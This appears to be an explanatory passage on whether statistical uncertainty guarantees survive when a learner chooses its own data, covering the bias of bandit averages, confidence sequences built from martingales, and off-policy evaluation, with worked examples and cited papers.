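# Do uncertainty guarantees survive when a learner chooses its own data?

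## What an uncertainty guarantee promises, and what changes when the learner picks its data

An uncertainty guarantee is a mathematical statement about how often an estimate or prediction will miss the true value. The best-known example is the 95% confidence interval, a range computed from data by a method that captures the true value in at least 95% of studies run the same way. Proofs of such guarantees usually assume that the researcher chose what data to gather without looking at the results, either by fixing the plan in advance or by drawing the sample at random.

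Many learning systems instead use adaptive data collection, in which the rule for gathering data depends on the results so far. A clinical trial may steer new patients towards the treatment that has done better, and an online shop may show more visitors the version of a page that has sold more. Algorithms that collect data this way now run on digital platforms and in digital health, public policy and online education, according to *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026). The people who run them still want intervals and probabilities from the data, but the usual proofs don't apply without changes.

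### Four promises

Suppose a clinic compares two drugs, A and B, and records whether each patient recovers. Its doctors could ask for four kinds of guarantee, which people often confuse.

**Coverage of a fixed quantity.** The doctors may want to know the recovery rate of drug A. That rate is an unknown number, but it does not vary. Jerzy Neyman built the theory of confidence intervals around this case in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937). Write θ for the rate and C for the interval; the guarantee is then

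P(θ ∈ C) ≥ 1 − α, for every possible value of θ,

with α = 0.05 for a 95% interval. The randomness sits entirely in C, whose endpoints depend on which patients happened to recover. Coverage is the probability on the left. Song, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs*, describe it as how often intervals contain the true value "across repeated datasets". They reviewed 36 health and biostatistics studies of adaptive experiments and found that only five of the 12 for which interval coverage was relevant had checked it numerically.

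Coverage is a property of the procedure before the data arrive. Once the doctors have a particular interval, say 0.61 to 0.74, it either contains the rate or does not, and the theory assigns no probability to either outcome. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* calls the contrary belief the "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy", and the review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* finds it common even among people with long experience. The distinction matters more than usual under adaptive collection, because the learner makes different choices in each of the "repeated datasets".

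**Coverage of the next label.** A doctor with a new patient cares less about the average rate than about what will happen to this person. The guarantee she wants concerns a set of possible outcomes, computed from past data and from the patient's features X:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where Y is the outcome, or label, that nobody has yet seen. Now the past data, the new patient and the outcome are all random. Conformal prediction, a method that turns any model's errors on calibration data into such sets, achieves this with few assumptions, the main one being that past and new cases could have come in any order (exchangeability).

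A prediction set for a label has to be wider than an interval for a rate. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, give the extreme case, in which every patient has exactly a 50% chance of recovery. With enough data, an interval for that chance can shrink to a point. A 90% prediction set must still list both outcomes for at least 80% of patients, because more data can't help predict which patients will recover.

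This guarantee holds only on average. Sets that cover 100% of younger patients and 80% of older ones satisfy a 90% guarantee if the two groups are equally large. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) notes that the guarantee also allows an unlucky batch of past data to produce sets that miss nearly every future label, provided such batches are rare enough for the average to hold.

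**Calibration of stated probabilities.** The clinic may instead run a model f that gives each patient a probability of recovery. The model is calibrated if, among the patients to whom it gives 70%, about 70% recover, and likewise at every other value:

P(Y = 1 | f(X)) = f(X).

Calibration treats the model as fixed and the patient as random, and it averages over all patients who received the same predicted probability. It is a weak requirement, because a model that predicts the overall recovery rate for every patient is perfectly calibrated but gives doctors no information about which patients will recover.

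The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and observed frequency. In practice, analysts sort the stated probabilities into bins and compare the average confidence with the observed frequency in each bin. A low binned score can hide almost all of the true error. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a model whose stated probabilities all lie very close to one half, although the features determine each outcome with certainty. Its true calibration error is one half, but with two bins the measured error is close to zero because the errors within each bin cancel.

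**A posterior that is right on average over a prior.** A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of drug A's recovery rate, and updates it with the data to get a posterior. *Bayesian prediction intervals for assessing P-value variability in prospective replication studies* describes the endpoints of a Bayesian interval as fixed numbers and the unknown quantity as random, which reverses Neyman's arrangement.

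The corresponding guarantee for a posterior averages over many possible worlds, each with a recovery rate drawn from the prior. In each world, we run the trial and compute the posterior. Among all the runs in which the posterior gives 90% probability to some claim, the claim is true in 90%. Statisticians call this calibration too, although the calibration of a model averages over patients in one world. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) notes that the guarantee holds under any stopping rule as long as the prior does not depend on that rule. The same paper notes that the average is over a prior "that perhaps does not reflect one's beliefs fully". If the prior made the true rate improbable, the posterior may be badly misleading even though the guarantee holds.

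### Where belief enters the choice of data

Bibaut and Kallus (2024), in *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments*, describe adaptive experiments in a way that shows exactly what the learner changes. In each round t the learner takes an action and the world returns an observation. Leaving aside the starting conditions, the probability of a whole dataset is a product over rounds of two factors:

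g_t(action | everything seen so far) × q(observation | action and relevant past).

The factor g_t is the learner's rule for choosing, which may change from round to round. The factor q describes how the world responds, which does not change, and the quantity of interest, such as a recovery rate, depends only on q. In a conventional experiment every g_t is fixed before the first observation, whereas in an adaptive one g_t depends on earlier observations, and the learner's beliefs affect the data through it. Four settings cover most of the cases that matter.

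In a **bandit** problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and sees a noisy reward only for the one it picked. It uses its estimates of each arm's reward to choose. The greedy rule picks the arm with the highest average reward so far, while other rules favour arms about which the learner is still unsure. In a contextual bandit, the learner first sees features of each case, such as a patient's age, and can pick a different arm for each kind of case.

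In **reinforcement learning**, an action affects the learner's reward and the situation it faces next. A robot that turns left sees what is on the left. The learner's beliefs therefore affect both what it does in each situation and which situations it encounters.

**Active learning** starts with a large stock of unlabelled examples and a limited budget for labels. The learner requests labels for the examples it expects to be most useful, often those on which its current model is least certain. The labels may be accurate, but the learner's current model influences which examples receive them.

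In **self-play**, a system learns a game by playing against current or past copies of itself. Its present strategy determines both players' moves, and therefore almost entirely determines which positions it encounters. The rules of the game stay fixed, but the opponent changes with each update, so a win rate against the current opponent measures something different each time.

In all four cases, the learner's rule uses the past to assign each option a probability before the outcome arrives. This probability is the option's propensity. Suppose a rule picks the leading arm 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of two arms at random. The leader then has a propensity of 0.95 and the other arm 0.05, and these values swap whenever the lead changes. A rule that always picks the arm with the best score, without any randomness, has propensities of one and zero, which is a problem for methods that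 divide by them.

Each promise averages over something, and adaptive collection affects those averages in different ways.

| Promise | What the percentage averages over | What changes when the learner picks its data |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of a fixed quantity | Repetitions of the study, at each possible true value | Each repetition samples different options, in different amounts |
| Coverage of the next label | Past data, the next case and its label | The learner may pick the next case, which then need not resemble the past ones |
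| Calibration of stated probabilities | Cases that received the same stated probability | The cases available for checking may differ from those on which people use the model |
| Posterior right over a prior | Unknown values drawn from the prior, with their data | The average survives if the rule uses only recorded data; it remains an average over the prior |

Running the same bandit algorithm twice on the same population typically gives two different sequences of rewards, so a repetition has to include the algorithm's choices. Bibaut and Kallus mostly study guarantees that average over the observations, the choices, the stopping time and even the question asked. A guarantee can also require coverage among only the repetitions in which the learner made the choices it actually made. A method that meets the first kind of guarantee doesn't necessarily meet the second.

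### When to stop, what to sample, what to report

A study can be adaptive at three points, which Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo call stopping, sampling and choosing (*Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, 2019).

A stopping rule determines when the study ends. For example, the clinic might halt its trial as soon as the gap between the two recovery rates passes some threshold. The decision can depend only on what has been observed by then.

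Sampling concerns what to observe next, as when the clinic gives the next patient whichever drug has done better so far. A study can use its results to guide sampling without using them to decide when to stop, and vice versa. The clinic could alternate strictly between the drugs and still stop when the results look good, or it could fix the number of patients in advance and use the results so far to choose the next patient's drug.

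Choosing happens after the data are in. If the clinic reports an interval only for the drug that came out ahead, the quantity in the report is random, because another run might have produced a different winner. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo add a variant they call rewinding in a companion paper, *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (2019). In rewinding, the analyst goes back to an earlier moment, such as when a drug's average was highest, and reports the figure from then. No stopping rule could have picked out that moment at the time, because recognising a peak requires seeing the later data.

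These sources of dependence can push an ordinary average in opposite directions, and correcting for one may not correct for the others. Suppose that each of ten arms has a 95% interval that is valid whenever the study stops, which solves the stopping problem. The chance that at least one of the ten intervals misses the true value can still be as high as 50%, so an analyst who reports only the most striking arm has no 95% guarantee for it. Statisticians have long studied selective inference, which deals with findings chosen after looking at the data, but *Selective Randomization Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (2024) found "strikingly, little work" applying those methods to data that were themselves collected adaptively.

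### Gathering data and reusing data

A related problem arises when an analyst runs a series of tests on a single fixed dataset, letting each result suggest the next test. After enough attempts, something will look significant by luck. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes this from adaptive collection, where the dataset itself depends on earlier results. An analyst with a fixed, properly drawn sample can therefore trust any single analysis planned beforehand. With adaptive collection, even a planned analysis can be distorted. For example, a plain average of one arm's rewards may be biased even if the analyst chose it before the first pull.

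The two problems are still closely related. Neel and Roth (2018), in *Mitigating Bias in Adaptive Data Gathering via Differential Privacy*, call them dual and show how to turn one into the other. If someone drew the reward that every arm would give in every round and wrote them all in a table before a bandit started, each pull would uncover one cell. The learner's rule for choosing the next pull would then be a question about a fixed dataset, and the history would have exactly the same probabilities as if each reward were drawn at the time of the pull.

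This lets Neel and Roth borrow results from the theory of reused data. If the collection rule is differentially private, meaning that changing any one reward could barely alter the probabilities of the learner's choices, the bias in the collected data stays small. But most of the table is still never seen, because the learner observes only the rewards of the arms it pulls. Someone who doubts the analysis therefore can't go back to the whole table, as they could with a fixed dataset.

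### Four answers and five disputes

Researchers have defended four ways to keep a guarantee valid. Martingale methods give intervals that hold under any rule that chooses each data point without using its outcome. Reweighting the data, or collecting them in a more stable way, can make the ordinary intervals valid again. Bayesians argue that a posterior needs no correction, and conformal prediction methods adjust prediction sets for the shift that the learner causes. How much these approaches help depends on five disputed questions: how much wider valid intervals must be, whether the assumptions hold in systems in use, whether selection bias matters in active learning, whether a learner ever collects the data that would correct its errors, and whether language models trained on their own outputs stay calibrated.

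## How choosing data by results biases ordinary averages

All four camps accept that when a learner uses its results to decide what to sample next, the plain average of an option's rewards is usually biased. Bias is the gap between the true value and what an estimate averages to over many repetitions of the whole procedure. It can appear with as few as three observations.

### Two arms and three pulls

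Nie and colleagues give the smallest example. Two arms each give a reward of 0 or 1, with true means m1 and m2. The learner pulls each arm once, then pulls the one with the higher reward again, choosing arm 1 if they tie. The first two pulls have four possible outcomes.

| First rewards (arm 1, arm 2) | Probability | Third pull | Expected final average of arm 1 | The same, if m1 = m2 = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
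| 1, 1 | m1 m2 | Arm 1 | (1 + m1)/2 | 0.75 |
| 1, 0 | m1(1 − m2) | Arm 1 | (1 + m1)/2 | 0.75 |
| 0, 0 | (1 − m1)(1 − m2) | Arm 1 | m1/2 | 0.25 |
| 0, 1 | (1 − m1) m2 | Arm 2 | 0 | 0 |

If the learner gave arm 1 the third pull in every case, arm 1's average would always cover two pulls and would be right on average. Only the last row departs from this. A second pull there would have raised the expected average from 0 to m1/2, but the learner never makes it. The bias is therefore the probability of that row times the missing amount:

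bias of arm 1 = −(1 − m1) m2 × m1/2 = −½ m1(1 − m1) m2.

When both means are 0.5, the four rows are equally likely and arm 1's expected average is 0.4375 instead of 0.5. The same reasoning gives arm 2 a bias of −½ m2(1 − m2)(1 − m1), so its expected average is also 0.4375. The better arm can have the larger bias. With means of 0.9 and 0.8, arm 1's bias is −0.036 and arm 2's is −0.008.

The individual rewards are unbiased. Suppose a company runs this experiment in a thousand towns, with both means at 0.5. Dividing the total of arm 1's rewards across all towns by its total number of pulls gives close to 0.5. Averaging arm 1's rewards within each town and then averaging the thousand results gives close to 0.4375. The second result is lower because it gives a town with one pull of arm 1 as much weight as a town with two, and in every one-pull town arm 1's reward was 0.

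Shin and colleagues turn this into a general formula. For an arm chosen in advance,

bias = −Cov(average, number of pulls) / E[number of pulls],

as long as the expected number of pulls is finite. The covariance is positive when the arm tends to get more pulls in runs where its average is high. In the example it is about 0.109 and the expected number of pulls is 1.75, which gives −0.0625, the same answer as the table.

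### Why bad luck lasts

Nie and colleagues prove that the bias is never upward, for any arm and any fixed number of rounds, if the learner's rule meets two conditions. The first, Exploit, is that raising an arm's average, with everything else the same, never makes the learner pass over an arm it would have pulled. The second, independence of irrelevant options, is that when the learner passes over an arm, that arm's past rewards don't affect which other arm it pulls. With only two arms, the first condition is enough. The bias is zero only if the number of times the learner pulls an arm doesn't depend on that arm's own rewards.

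Most standard bandit algorithms meet both conditions. The greedy rule, which picks the arm with the highest average so far, meets them, as does ε-greedy, which does the same but picks at random with a small probability ε. Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms also meet them. They add a bonus to each arm's average that shrinks as the arm is pulled more, then pick the arm with the highest total. Thompson sampling, which draws a mean for each arm from the posterior and picks the arm with the highest draw, meets them in common settings.

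An arm's average is biased downward because later rewards correct lucky starts more often than unlucky ones. If an arm's first rewards are unusually high, the learner keeps pulling it, and the new rewards bring its average back down towards the true mean. If they are unusually low, the learner pulls the arm less, so its average stays too low.

Adaptive data collection generally biases least-squares estimates in linear regression as well as averages, because the noise in one response influences which inputs the learner selects later (Deshpande, Javanmard and Mehrabi, 2020, *Online Debiasing for Adaptively Collected High-dimensional Data*). Active learners also end up with a skewed sample, though researchers disagree about whether this does any harm.

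### How large the bias is

In short experiments, the bias can be as large as the effect being studied. Nie and colleagues simulated arms whose rewards had Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, running each setting 1,000 times. The two-arm problem had means of 1.0 and 0.75, and the five-arm problem added arms with means of 0.5, 0.38 and 0.25. The simulations included lil' UCB, a version of UCB designed to find the best arm.

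| Arms and pulls | lil' UCB | ε-greedy (ε = 0.1) | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, 8 pulls | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.29 |
| 2 arms, 16 pulls | −0.29 | −0.25 | −0.32 |
| 5 arms, 20 pulls | −0.32 | −0.31 | −0.35 |
| 5 arms, 40 pulls | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.37 |

The true gap between the two arms is 0.25, so the bias in the first two rows is at least as large as the difference a researcher would want to measure. In another simulation, with five arms and 100 pulls, at least three of the five averages fell below their true means in 59% of runs under ε-greedy and 74% under lil' UCB. Without adaptive collection, the figure would be 50%.

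More data usually reduces the bias, but not always. Under ε-greedy, the bias is close to zero in long runs because the rule keeps trying every arm at random. The greedy rule still had a bias of about −0.2 after 1,000 pulls, because it can abandon an arm after one bad reward and never try it again.

Shin and colleagues state in their companion paper that an arm's average converges to its true mean if the number of pulls grows without limit. It isn't enough for the *expected* number of pulls to do so. For example, a rule might abandon an arm forever if its first reward is extreme, and otherwise keep pulling it. The expected number of pulls then goes to infinity, but in a fixed share of runs the average stays at that extreme first value.

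For the same reason, they measure the information about an arm by its effective sample size, 1/E[1/N], where N is the number of pulls. If a learner pulls an arm 1,000 times in 90% of runs and once in the other 10%, the mean number of pulls is about 900, but the effective sample size is about 10.

Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, work out the size of the bias in long runs of UCB algorithms. They compare it with the standard error, the typical random error of an average based on the same number of observations. The answer depends on an arm's rank:

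- For an arm that is worse than the best, the bias is proportional to the *square* of the standard error. Under the standard algorithm, UCB1, both shrink slowly, because the learner's pulls of such an arm grow only like log T, where T is the total number of pulls. The bias relative to the standard error therefore shrinks only like 1/√(log T). The small sample is still the more serious problem, because it leaves a large random error.
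- For a single best arm, the bias is far smaller and soon becomes negligible.
- For arms tied for best, the bias relative to the standard error also shrinks only like 1/√(log T) under UCB1, even though the learner pulls these arms far more often.

That rate is extremely slow. For UCB1 with two arms that each return a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, the formula gives a bias of about 0.13 standard errors after a thousand pulls and 0.10 after a million. The bias persists for tied arms because the learner keeps switching between them in response to noise, so random variation in an arm's rewards strongly affects how often the learner pulls it. Ties matter in practice because "these two treatments are equally good" is a common null hypothesis.

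Exploring more reduces the bias but raises regret, the expected reward lost by not always pulling the best arm. Within this family of algorithms, halving the standardised bias of a tied-best or inferior arm eventually requires about four times the regret.

### When the bias turns upward

So far the analyst has picked an arm in advance and looked at it after a fixed number of pulls. People more often report the arm with the highest average. Suppose the analyst does this in the three-pull example, where both means are 0.5. The reported average is then 0.6875 in expectation, which is too high, even though each arm's own average is too low, at 0.4375 in expectation.

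Shin and colleagues explain both directions by asking what happens if one of an arm's rewards had been higher, with all the other potential rewards unchanged. They call a rule optimistic in three cases:

- Optimistic *sampling* gives the arm more pulls, which pushes its average down.
- Optimistic *stopping* ends the experiment sooner, which pushes the average up.
- Optimistic *choosing* makes the analyst more likely to report that arm, which also pushes the average up.

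Each result assumes that the other two parts of the procedure do not depend on the rewards. Optimistic sampling is a weaker requirement than the two conditions of Nie and colleagues combined, so it covers at least as many algorithms.

Deciding when to stop based on results can heavily bias an average, even if the choice of arms doesn't depend on results. Suppose a learner alternates between two arms whose rewards are 0 or 1, and stops the first time arm 1 gives a reward of 1. If arm 1's true mean is 0.5, the expected value of its average at stopping is about 0.69. The bias arises because runs with an early 1 stop before later rewards can lower the average, while runs that start with 0s continue until a 1 raises it.

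Shin and colleagues tested the downward case on three Gaussian arms with means of 1, 2 and 3 and a standard deviation of 1. They ran the greedy rule, UCB and Thompson sampling for 200 pulls each and repeated the experiment 10,000 times. Every arm's average was too low under every algorithm. In a second simulation, they alternated between two arms and stopped early if a sequential test indicated that arm 1 was better. Arm 1's average was too high and arm 2's was too low, so the estimated difference between them was too large.

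The lil' UCB algorithm combines all three kinds of rule. It samples adaptively, stops when one arm has received a large enough share of the pulls, and reports that arm. Shin and colleagues prove that the reported arm's average is always biased upward. Higher rewards make an arm more likely to win and let it win after fewer pulls, and together these effects outweigh the downward bias from adaptive sampling. In their simulations, the overestimate was larger when the arms' true means were far apart, because the algorithm stopped sooner and had less data.

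They call the title of Nie and colleagues' paper "misleading for practitioners", since a reader might take the average of a winning arm to be a cautious estimate. The two theorems don't conflict, because one concerns an arm named beforehand and the other can concern an arm picked by its results. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) separates the bias over all possible outcomes from the bias given that a particular arm turned out best, which is what someone about to deploy that arm needs to know. A similar upward bias affects Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that relies on the highest of several estimated values.

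### What it costs to remove the bias

The simplest way to remove this bias is to hold out data. Each time the learner picks an arm, it draws two rewards, uses one to guide later choices, and keeps the other for the final estimate. The held-out average is unbiased because its rewards never influenced the sampling. But with a fixed budget, only half the rewards go into the estimate. In short simulations by Nie and colleagues, the mean squared error, which counts both bias and random scatter, was between 1% and 35% higher with the held-out average than with the biased one.

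A second proposed method adjusts the likelihood of the rewards to account for the learner's choices. In those simulations, it left about 2% to 18% of the original bias and reduced the mean squared error in every setting, in some by more than half. However, the analyst has to know the exact selection rule, and the learner has to add random noise to its decisions while collecting the data. Like the first method, it therefore cannot correct a dataset already collected in the ordinary way.

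Another possibility is to make each reward matter less to later choices. Neel and Roth do this with differential privacy, and they put a limit on the bias that remains. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and no change to a single reward can multiply the probability of any set of choices by more than e^ε, then

|bias of an arm| ≤ (e^ε − 1) × the arm's true mean.

The proof is based on each reward's weight in the average, which is one divided by the arm's total pulls. A reward normally affects its own weight, because it changes how often the learner returns to the arm. Privacy limits that effect, and at ε = 0.05 the bound on the bias is about 5% of the true mean.

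In an experiment with 20 arms and 500 pulls, repeated 10,000 times, the arms' sample averages had an average absolute bias of 0.0698 under ordinary UCB. Under a differentially private version with ε = 0.05, the figure was 0.00176, and Neel and Roth could not distinguish any arm's bias from zero. The private algorithm earns less reward because it adds noise to its estimates, and at this setting it needs very long runs before its regret is reasonably low.

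With ε = 400 and 100,000 pulls, the private version had similar regret to ordinary UCB and about one-seventh of the bias. The theorem's bound is far too large to be useful at ε = 400. The experiment suggests that a little noise can greatly reduce bias, but it doesn't guarantee the same result elsewhere.

### A biased average inside a valid interval

An interval can have valid coverage even when the average is biased. It can be centred slightly too low on average and still contain the true value at the stated rate.

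The tied-arm case shows that a small bias may matter little. In one example, UCB1 makes a million pulls on two equally good arms, whose rewards are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5. The approximation derived by Wang and colleagues implies that a nominal 5% test for whether an arm's mean is lower than claimed gives a false alarm about 5.5% of the time, while the opposite test gives one about 4.5% of the time. In a two-sided test, or the matching two-sided interval, the excess and the shortfall cancel to a first approximation.

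Other cases are much worse. Neel and Roth ran a contextual version of UCB for 500 rounds, picked the arm it had used most, and tested a regression coefficient whose true value was zero. In 1,000 repetitions, 76% of the p-values fell below 0.05, where a valid test would give 5%. Another problem besides bias is that, under some algorithms, the estimate's distribution doesn't approach the bell shape that ordinary intervals assume.

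Removing bias is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for coverage. Suppose the rewards in the three-pull experiment are instead Gaussian with known variance. The learner pulls arm 1 either once or twice, and an analyst can prepare an interval for each case, extending 2.24 standard errors on either side of the average instead of the usual 1.96. Each interval misses the true mean 2.5% of the time, so the chance that at least one misses is at most 5%. The reported interval therefore has at least 95% coverage, however the learner's choices determine which one is reported, even though its centre is still too low on average.

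This argument applies even if we don't know the learner's rule, but it can make the intervals much wider. With a thousand possible numbers of pulls, dividing the 5% equally among them would require about 4.06 standard errors on each side. Confidence sequences give the same kind of protection but divide the permitted error more efficiently.

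## The view that guarantees hold under any selection rule: martingales and confidence sequences

Supporters of martingale methods start from the fact that a learner can choose which arm to pull but not the reward that comes back. If every choice comes before the outcome it concerns, a fair bet on that outcome stays fair however the learner chose, and a statistician can turn a long series of fair bets into an interval. The interval then holds under any sampling rule and any stopping rule, even if the statistician knows neither.

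Such an interval belongs to a confidence sequence, which supplies a new interval after every observation. Write θ for the true value and C_t for the interval after t observations. An ordinary interval has 95% coverage at each t taken separately, whereas a 95% confidence sequence satisfies

P(θ ∈ C_t for every t at once) ≥ 0.95.

The difference matters to anyone who looks at the data more than once. Each ordinary interval may contain the true value 95% of the time, but an analyst who keeps recomputing it will eventually get one that doesn't.

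Jean Ville worked out the theory of betting against a probability in 1939, Abraham Wald launched sequential testing in the 1940s, and Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins defined confidence sequences in 1967. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues write in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (2022) that these ideas stayed in a small niche until about 2017. They cite an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant. Statisticians had condemned this practice for decades with little effect, and Ramdas and colleagues would rather give researchers methods that permit it.

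### From a fair bet to an interval

Take one arm with true mean μ, and call the difference between a reward and μ the noise. Suppose for now that the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. Let S be the total noise over all the arm's pulls so far and N the number of those pulls. Fix any number L and define

M = exp(L × S − L² × N/2).

Before the first pull, S and N are zero, so M equals 1. If the learner pulls a different arm in a later round, S and N don't change, so neither does M. If it pulls this arm, M is multiplied by exp(L × noise − L²/2), which has an expected value of exactly 1 for Gaussian noise. The expected value is still 1 given the past and the choice of arm, because the learner chooses before the noise arrives, even if it bases that choice on everything it has seen.

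In both cases the expected next value of M equals its current value. A quantity with this property is called a martingale. *Mixture Martingales Revisited with Applications to Sequential Tests and Confidence Intervals* (Kaufmann and Koolen, 2018) gives the same two-case argument for any sampling rule and for a wide family of reward distributions, including rewards of 0 or 1.

Other kinds of noise make M a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value is no higher than its present one. Suppose the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability and L is 0.5. Each pull then multiplies M by about 1.455 or 0.535, which average 0.995. The proof still holds because it requires only that M doesn't grow on average.

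This argument holds even though an arm's average is biased, because M uses S and N separately and we divide by N only after establishing the probability statement.

That statement is Ville's inequality. If a nonnegative supermartingale starts at 1, then

P(M ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

This is because the expected value of M is still at most 1 if we stop the first time M reaches 1/α, which is 20 when α = 0.05. If M reached 20 with a probability above 5%, those runs alone would push the expected value above 1.

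So with probability at least 95%, M stays below 20 for ever. Taking logarithms and rearranging, for a positive L, puts a limit on the noise in the arm's average:

S/N < log(20)/(L × N) + L/2, for every N at once.

This bound is valid but looser than necessary. With L at 0.5, the second term stays at 0.25 however many pulls the learner makes, so the margin never falls below 0.25. A smaller L makes the bound tighter in the long run but looser early on.

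Robbins and others solved this by averaging M over many values of L. An average of martingales that all start at 1 is also a martingale starting at 1, so Ville's inequality still applies. If the weights follow a Gaussian curve centred on zero with variance 1/ρ, the average has a closed form:

√(ρ/(N + ρ)) × exp(S² / (2(N + ρ))).

Requiring this to stay below 1/α and solving for S gives a two-sided interval around the arm's average reward, with half-width

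√((N + ρ) × log((N + ρ)/(ρα²))) / N.

This is the normal mixture bound from *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018). With ρ = 10, α = 0.05 and 100 pulls, its half-width is √(110 × log 4,400)/100, or about 0.304, compared with 1.96/√100, or 0.196, for a fixed-sample interval. The confidence sequence therefore extends about 3.04 standard errors on each side. Dividing the error equally among a thousand possible numbers of pulls would require 4.06 standard errors and would give no protection after the thousandth pull.

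The analyst has to fix ρ before seeing the data. It determines the sample size at which the interval is tightest relative to a fixed-sample one, about 82 pulls for ρ = 10. Planning for too few observations widens the interval only slightly. Howard and colleagues calculate that with 100 times as many observations as planned, the half-width rises from about 3.0 to 3.6 standard errors.

Howard and colleagues prove that three guarantees for a confidence sequence are equivalent: all the intervals are correct at once with probability 95%, the interval at any stopping time is correct with probability 95%, and the same is true at any time, including one chosen in hindsight. An analyst can therefore look back for the moment when a drug's average peaked and report the interval from that moment.

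### Testing by betting

M is also the wealth of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that the arm's mean is μ. L sets the size and direction of her bets, and averaging over L is the same as splitting the first dollar among many strategies. If the claim is true, no strategy makes money on average, so the chance of ever turning one dollar into 20 is at most 5%. Reaching 20 dollars is therefore evidence against the claim.

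Ramdas and colleagues base statistical testing in general on this idea. Before each observation, a sceptic of the hypothesis buys a ticket with a non-negative payoff that depends on the outcome. If the hypothesis is true, the expected payoff is at most the ticket's price. She then puts all her money into the next ticket, and her wealth measures the evidence against the hypothesis. She can stop, continue or move to another experiment, because each new bet is fair given what has already happened.

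Betting badly slows a test down but doesn't make it invalid. When the hypothesis and its alternative are fully specified, the bet that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth under the alternative is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the new observation under the alternative divided by its probability under the hypothesis. When the alternative is vague, the sceptic can spread her money over many versions of it. This spread looks like a Bayesian prior, and a ratio of prior to posterior can also serve as a wealth process. The 5% guarantee holds even if nobody believes the prior.

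Many hypotheses cover a collection of probability distributions. One way to test such a hypothesis is to play a separate game against each distribution and report the lowest wealth among them. The result is an e-process, a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value under the hypothesis is at most one at any stopping time. For some hypotheses, such as the hypothesis that data are exchangeable, no single game lets the sceptic gain anything, but e-processes still work. Another way to test exchangeability is to hide part of the data from the sceptic. The conformal tests that some deployed systems use to detect change are based on this approach.

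The look-back guarantee is weaker for e-processes than for intervals. An e-process that peaked at 15 and fell back to 2 does not provide evidence of strength 15, because its expected value at the peak can exceed one. Ville's inequality bounds only the probability of a high peak, with at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

### No other route to anytime validity

Supporters of the martingale approach can also claim that no other approach does better. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2020), in *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales*, call a method admissible if no other valid method is at least as good in every case and better in some. For confidence sequences, better means narrower. They prove that every admissible confidence sequence, sequential test or e-process must use nonnegative martingales, explicitly or implicitly. A similar result holds for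 p-values. For any anytime-valid method, there is therefore one built from martingales that is at least as good.

The theorem doesn't determine which martingale to use. Tightening an interval at one sample size loosens it at another, so there are infinitely many admissible choices. The theorem also applies only when validity is required at every stopping time, so someone who runs a bandit for a fixed number of rounds might think it irrelevant.

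A learner with two arms can stop pulling the first at any point and spend the remaining rounds on the second. An interval for the first arm that holds under *every* sampling rule must therefore be valid at every stopping time up to the end of the experiment. To get narrower intervals, an analyst has to know something about the sampling rule or control it.

### Evaluating a policy that nobody has used

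In an ordinary bandit, an arm's rewards have the same distribution whenever the learner pulls it. In a contextual bandit, rewards also depend on context, such as a patient's age, which makes estimation harder. If a learner gives drug A mainly to younger patients, the average recovery rate among those treated is not the rate that would result from giving it to everyone. Off-policy evaluation uses data collected under one policy to estimate what a different policy would have achieved.

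The solution uses propensities. For each patient, divide the probability that the new policy would have chosen the treatment actually given by the probability that the learner chose it. This ratio is the importance weight w. Multiplying it by the reward R gives a quantity whose expected value is the new policy's average reward, or value. A sceptic can bet against any claimed value v by multiplying her wealth after each patient by

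1 + λ(wR − v),

where she sets the bet λ beforehand and keeps it small enough that her wealth can't become negative. If v is correct, the bet is fair. The values of v against which she has not become rich form the confidence sequence.

Suppose the learner assigns drug A with probability 0.5, and the clinic wants to know what would happen if everyone received it. The weight is 2 for a patient who received A and 0 for anyone else. The sceptic tests the claim that the recovery rate would be 50%, using λ = 0.5. Her wealth is multiplied by 1.75 when a patient receives A and recovers, and by 0.75 otherwise. If the claim is true, a patient receives A and recovers with probability 0.25, so the expected factor is exactly 1. If the rate is really 80%, her wealth typically reaches 20 after about 60 patients. Doubling λ would be just as valid, but she would usually lose money even though the claim is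 false, because a few large gains wouldn't make up for the many losses.

Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas introduced this approach in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) for data collected by a fixed policy. They proposed using it for "gated deployment", in which the current policy keeps collecting data until the confidence sequence rules out that it is better than a new policy, which then replaces it.

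*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to a policy that learns as it collects data. The bet stays fair as long as the learner fixes its probabilities before each action and the analyst uses the probabilities that applied at the time. The extended method also subtracts a prediction of the reward, which narrows the intervals if the prediction is good. The intervals are valid even when the prediction is bad.

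Their intervals depend on how much the weighted rewards actually vary, and can be far narrower than intervals that depend on the largest possible weight. For example, a trial might give a new treatment to most people with probability 1/5 but to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1000. Most weights for the new treatment are then 5, and the largest is 1,000.

### Software releases and audits of AI systems

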